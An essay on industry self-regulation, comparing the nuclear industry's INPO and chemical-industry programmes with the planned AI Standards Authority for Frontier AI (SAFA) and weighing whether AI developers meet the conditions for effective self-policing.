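American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It became the best-known success of industry self-regulation, largely because *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) described an extraordinary transformation of safety at the country's reactors. The title refers to executives' shared fear that another accident anywhere might finish the whole industry, so that every company's future depended on the worst-run plant.

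The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates nuclear plants itself rather than relying on companies to assess themselves. Every two years or so, a team that includes experienced people from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant, watching the work and questioning staff, and INPO then grades the plant. It keeps its reports confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly but means the public can't check them. The chief executives meet once a year and learn how each company's plants were graded, which puts pressure on them not to come last in front of peers who understand the grades.

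INPO has other sources of influence besides embarrassment. A plant's grade affects what it pays the industry's own insurance company, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* explains. In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems. Its directors are all nuclear utility executives, so an executive who resists INPO is resisting peers rather than outsiders.

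Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to solve the problems. In March 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the management had to change, and the two top executives left early the next year. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" when explaining why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

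It's hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and by 2010 most had none in a year. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and stationed full-time inspectors at the plants, and there were no American reactors outside INPO to compare with.

Inspections didn't prevent a near disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio either. In 2002, when INPO was more than 20 years old, workers discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, down to a thin steel lining. Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island, and that managers had repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart.

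The model has also been difficult to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that American nuclear plants stood on only 66 sites and belonged to 26 utilities, whereas the oil industry had many more companies, more varied technology, and executives who worried about revealing proprietary techniques. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that cooperation between oil companies raises antitrust concerns, which are less of a problem for regulated utilities. The oil industry did set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it inside its main lobbying group, whose dual role had worried the commission.

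### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

In "Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic" (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested what a regulator adds when companies have made the same promise. They studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves under an EPA programme. A company in the programme looks for its own violations, reports them and fixes them, and the EPA reduces or waives the penalties.

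Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Together, these findings fit Tyler and Blader's idea that people follow rules better when they see them as their own. A company that commits freely may care about the goal, and inspections stop it from losing ground to competitors that don't. It's also possible that the companies that came forward unprompted were already planning to improve.

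Sites with a poor record were much less likely to keep the promise. Short and Toffel had found the same pattern in an earlier paper, described in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). On average, sites that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals afterwards, but the improvement was clear only among sites with clean records. Regulators also scrutinized self-policing sites less. This too was clear only for sites with clean records, so regulators seem to have reduced scrutiny where that was justified.

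Short and Toffel's results suggest that voluntary commitments work better when a company makes them early and freely, under a regulator that is already watching everyone. AI companies have not committed under these conditions. They wrote their frameworks in 2023 with little threat of punishment, but almost nobody was inspecting them or their rivals. OpenAI made many of its 2026 promises under more scrutiny, but after a serious attack and with lawsuits pending or likely.

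### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

Andrew King later noted in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have outside groups or a threat of regulation to discipline members, impartial evaluation that often involves third parties, and a forum for revising the rules. INPO had all of these, and companies in its industry also expected to suffer for each other's mistakes.

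AI companies only partly share that exposure. A catastrophe caused by one model could lead to harsh restrictions on all of them. It could also kill their own staff, which gives them a more direct interest in safety than a chemical company has in keeping a distant river clean. But Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when a failure hurts the whole industry, each firm is tempted to leave the work of preventing it to the others. AI companies can also profit from a rival's trouble. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi observed that this left Anthropic in a strong position. By contrast, an electricity company in Ohio in the 1980s gained little when a plant in Pennsylvania closed, because regulation kept them from competing much for each other's customers.

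The same rivalry makes peer inspection difficult. Utilities could lend INPO their best engineers and learn something useful in return, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that could help OpenAI compete with it. Some cooperation is possible. In 2025, the two companies tested each other's released models and published the results, though neither examined how the other trained its models or guarded unreleased ones. Independent groups such as METR can go further, and METR's team at Anthropic is probably the closest AI equivalent to an INPO visit. But the team lacks the authority of inspectors who run the same kind of operation every day and whose bosses will discuss the findings with each other.

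Inspectors also need to know what good practice looks like. INPO borrowed heavily from the US Navy, which had run submarine reactors since the 1950s and had strict habits the new inspectors could teach. Nobody has decades of experience keeping a highly capable AI model under control. An INPO inspector who found a valve in the wrong position could point to a procedure, whereas competent AI researchers may disagree about whether a test result means a model is safe.

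What they do agree on can go out of date quickly. A reactor may run for 40 years without changing much, so a visit every two years is reasonable. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra ready for release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. AI inspectors would have to be present almost continuously and often judge training methods that didn't exist at their last visit. King's point about revising the rules therefore matters more for AI than it did for nuclear power. But frequent revision also makes it easier to hide a convenient change among the necessary ones.

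On sanctions, AI is closer to the chemical industry of the 1990s. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. An AI company that persuaded its rivals to delay a fourth company's model could be accused of running a cartel. thezvi argues that this problem disappears if the companies are responding to a law or a lawsuit, which is another reason for them to have government backing. AI companies also lack a shared insurer like the nuclear industry's, which can charge a careless plant more without anyone accusing it of wrongdoing.

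Of the conditions for effective self-regulation, AI is weakest on having a regulator to back it up. A nuclear plant can't operate without a federal licence, so a utility that ignores INPO risks losing its licence. American AI developers need no such licence. California may come closer to this kind of oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the state unveiled proposals in November 2026 that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. They also report that Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum standard. If either passes in a strong form, self-regulation would have the regulatory backing that INPO had and Responsible Care lacked.

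### The planned standards authority

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, and was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had apparently not launched it by early December.

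Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have preferred a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, links the failure to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

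Without government backing, SAFA would lack FINRA's power over its members, because an AI company that disliked the rules could leave and keep training models. American law, by contrast, requires nearly every stockbroking firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine its members and bar people from the profession. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

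| What INPO had | What the reported plan for SAFA offers |
|---|---|
| Every American company running a nuclear plant belonged. | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders. The first assessments probably wouldn't cover Meta or many developers of open models. |
| Experienced peers regularly inspected each plant. | SAFA would support outside testing before release and certify auditors. The planners haven't decided whether it would test models itself. |
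| Inspectors had a settled body of good practice. | SAFA would set standards for testing and for reporting safety incidents, and define how to carry out companies' existing promises. |
| Bad grades embarrassed executives and raised insurance costs. | The planners have not set out any enforcement powers. |
| The NRC could close a plant. | No government agency would oversee SAFA. |

The most useful item for safety frameworks is the plan to define how companies should carry out their promises. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes this as setting practical benchmarks for the three companies' existing public commitments. If SAFA defined "sufficient" safeguards, OpenAI would at least have to explain any shortfall against a standard it couldn't change alone. The founders would still have a lot of influence over that standard, though,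 and might settle on whatever the least careful of them already does.

SAFA could have reasonably strong expertise. 李 reports that the planners have discussed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and the former Anthropic trustee Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, though they hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. Both know the subject as well as anyone, but both would have conflicts of interest to manage. SAFA would certify auditors, and METR is one. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Federal testing could use the help, since some people in the industry doubt that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the money and technical staff to examine increasingly complex models.

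Membership is a bigger problem. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Responsible Care attracted dirty firms that wanted its good name, but SAFA might attract careful developers while less careful ones ignore it. Some critics in the industry also fear that SAFA's standards would hold back smaller competitors, especially developers of open models, who would have little say in writing them.

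According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that SAFA would solve much, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. This resembles the pattern Meyer and Rowan described. The companies have already made plenty of joint statements. On December 4, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies attended a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation.

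SAFA's plan is already more specific than that, and a weak programme can improve. By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry official quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King credits his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care. But those changes came about 13 years after the programme began, and they depended on public emissions data that let researchers show it wasn't working. SAFA could provide similar data for AI if it made members publish comparable records of their safety incidents.
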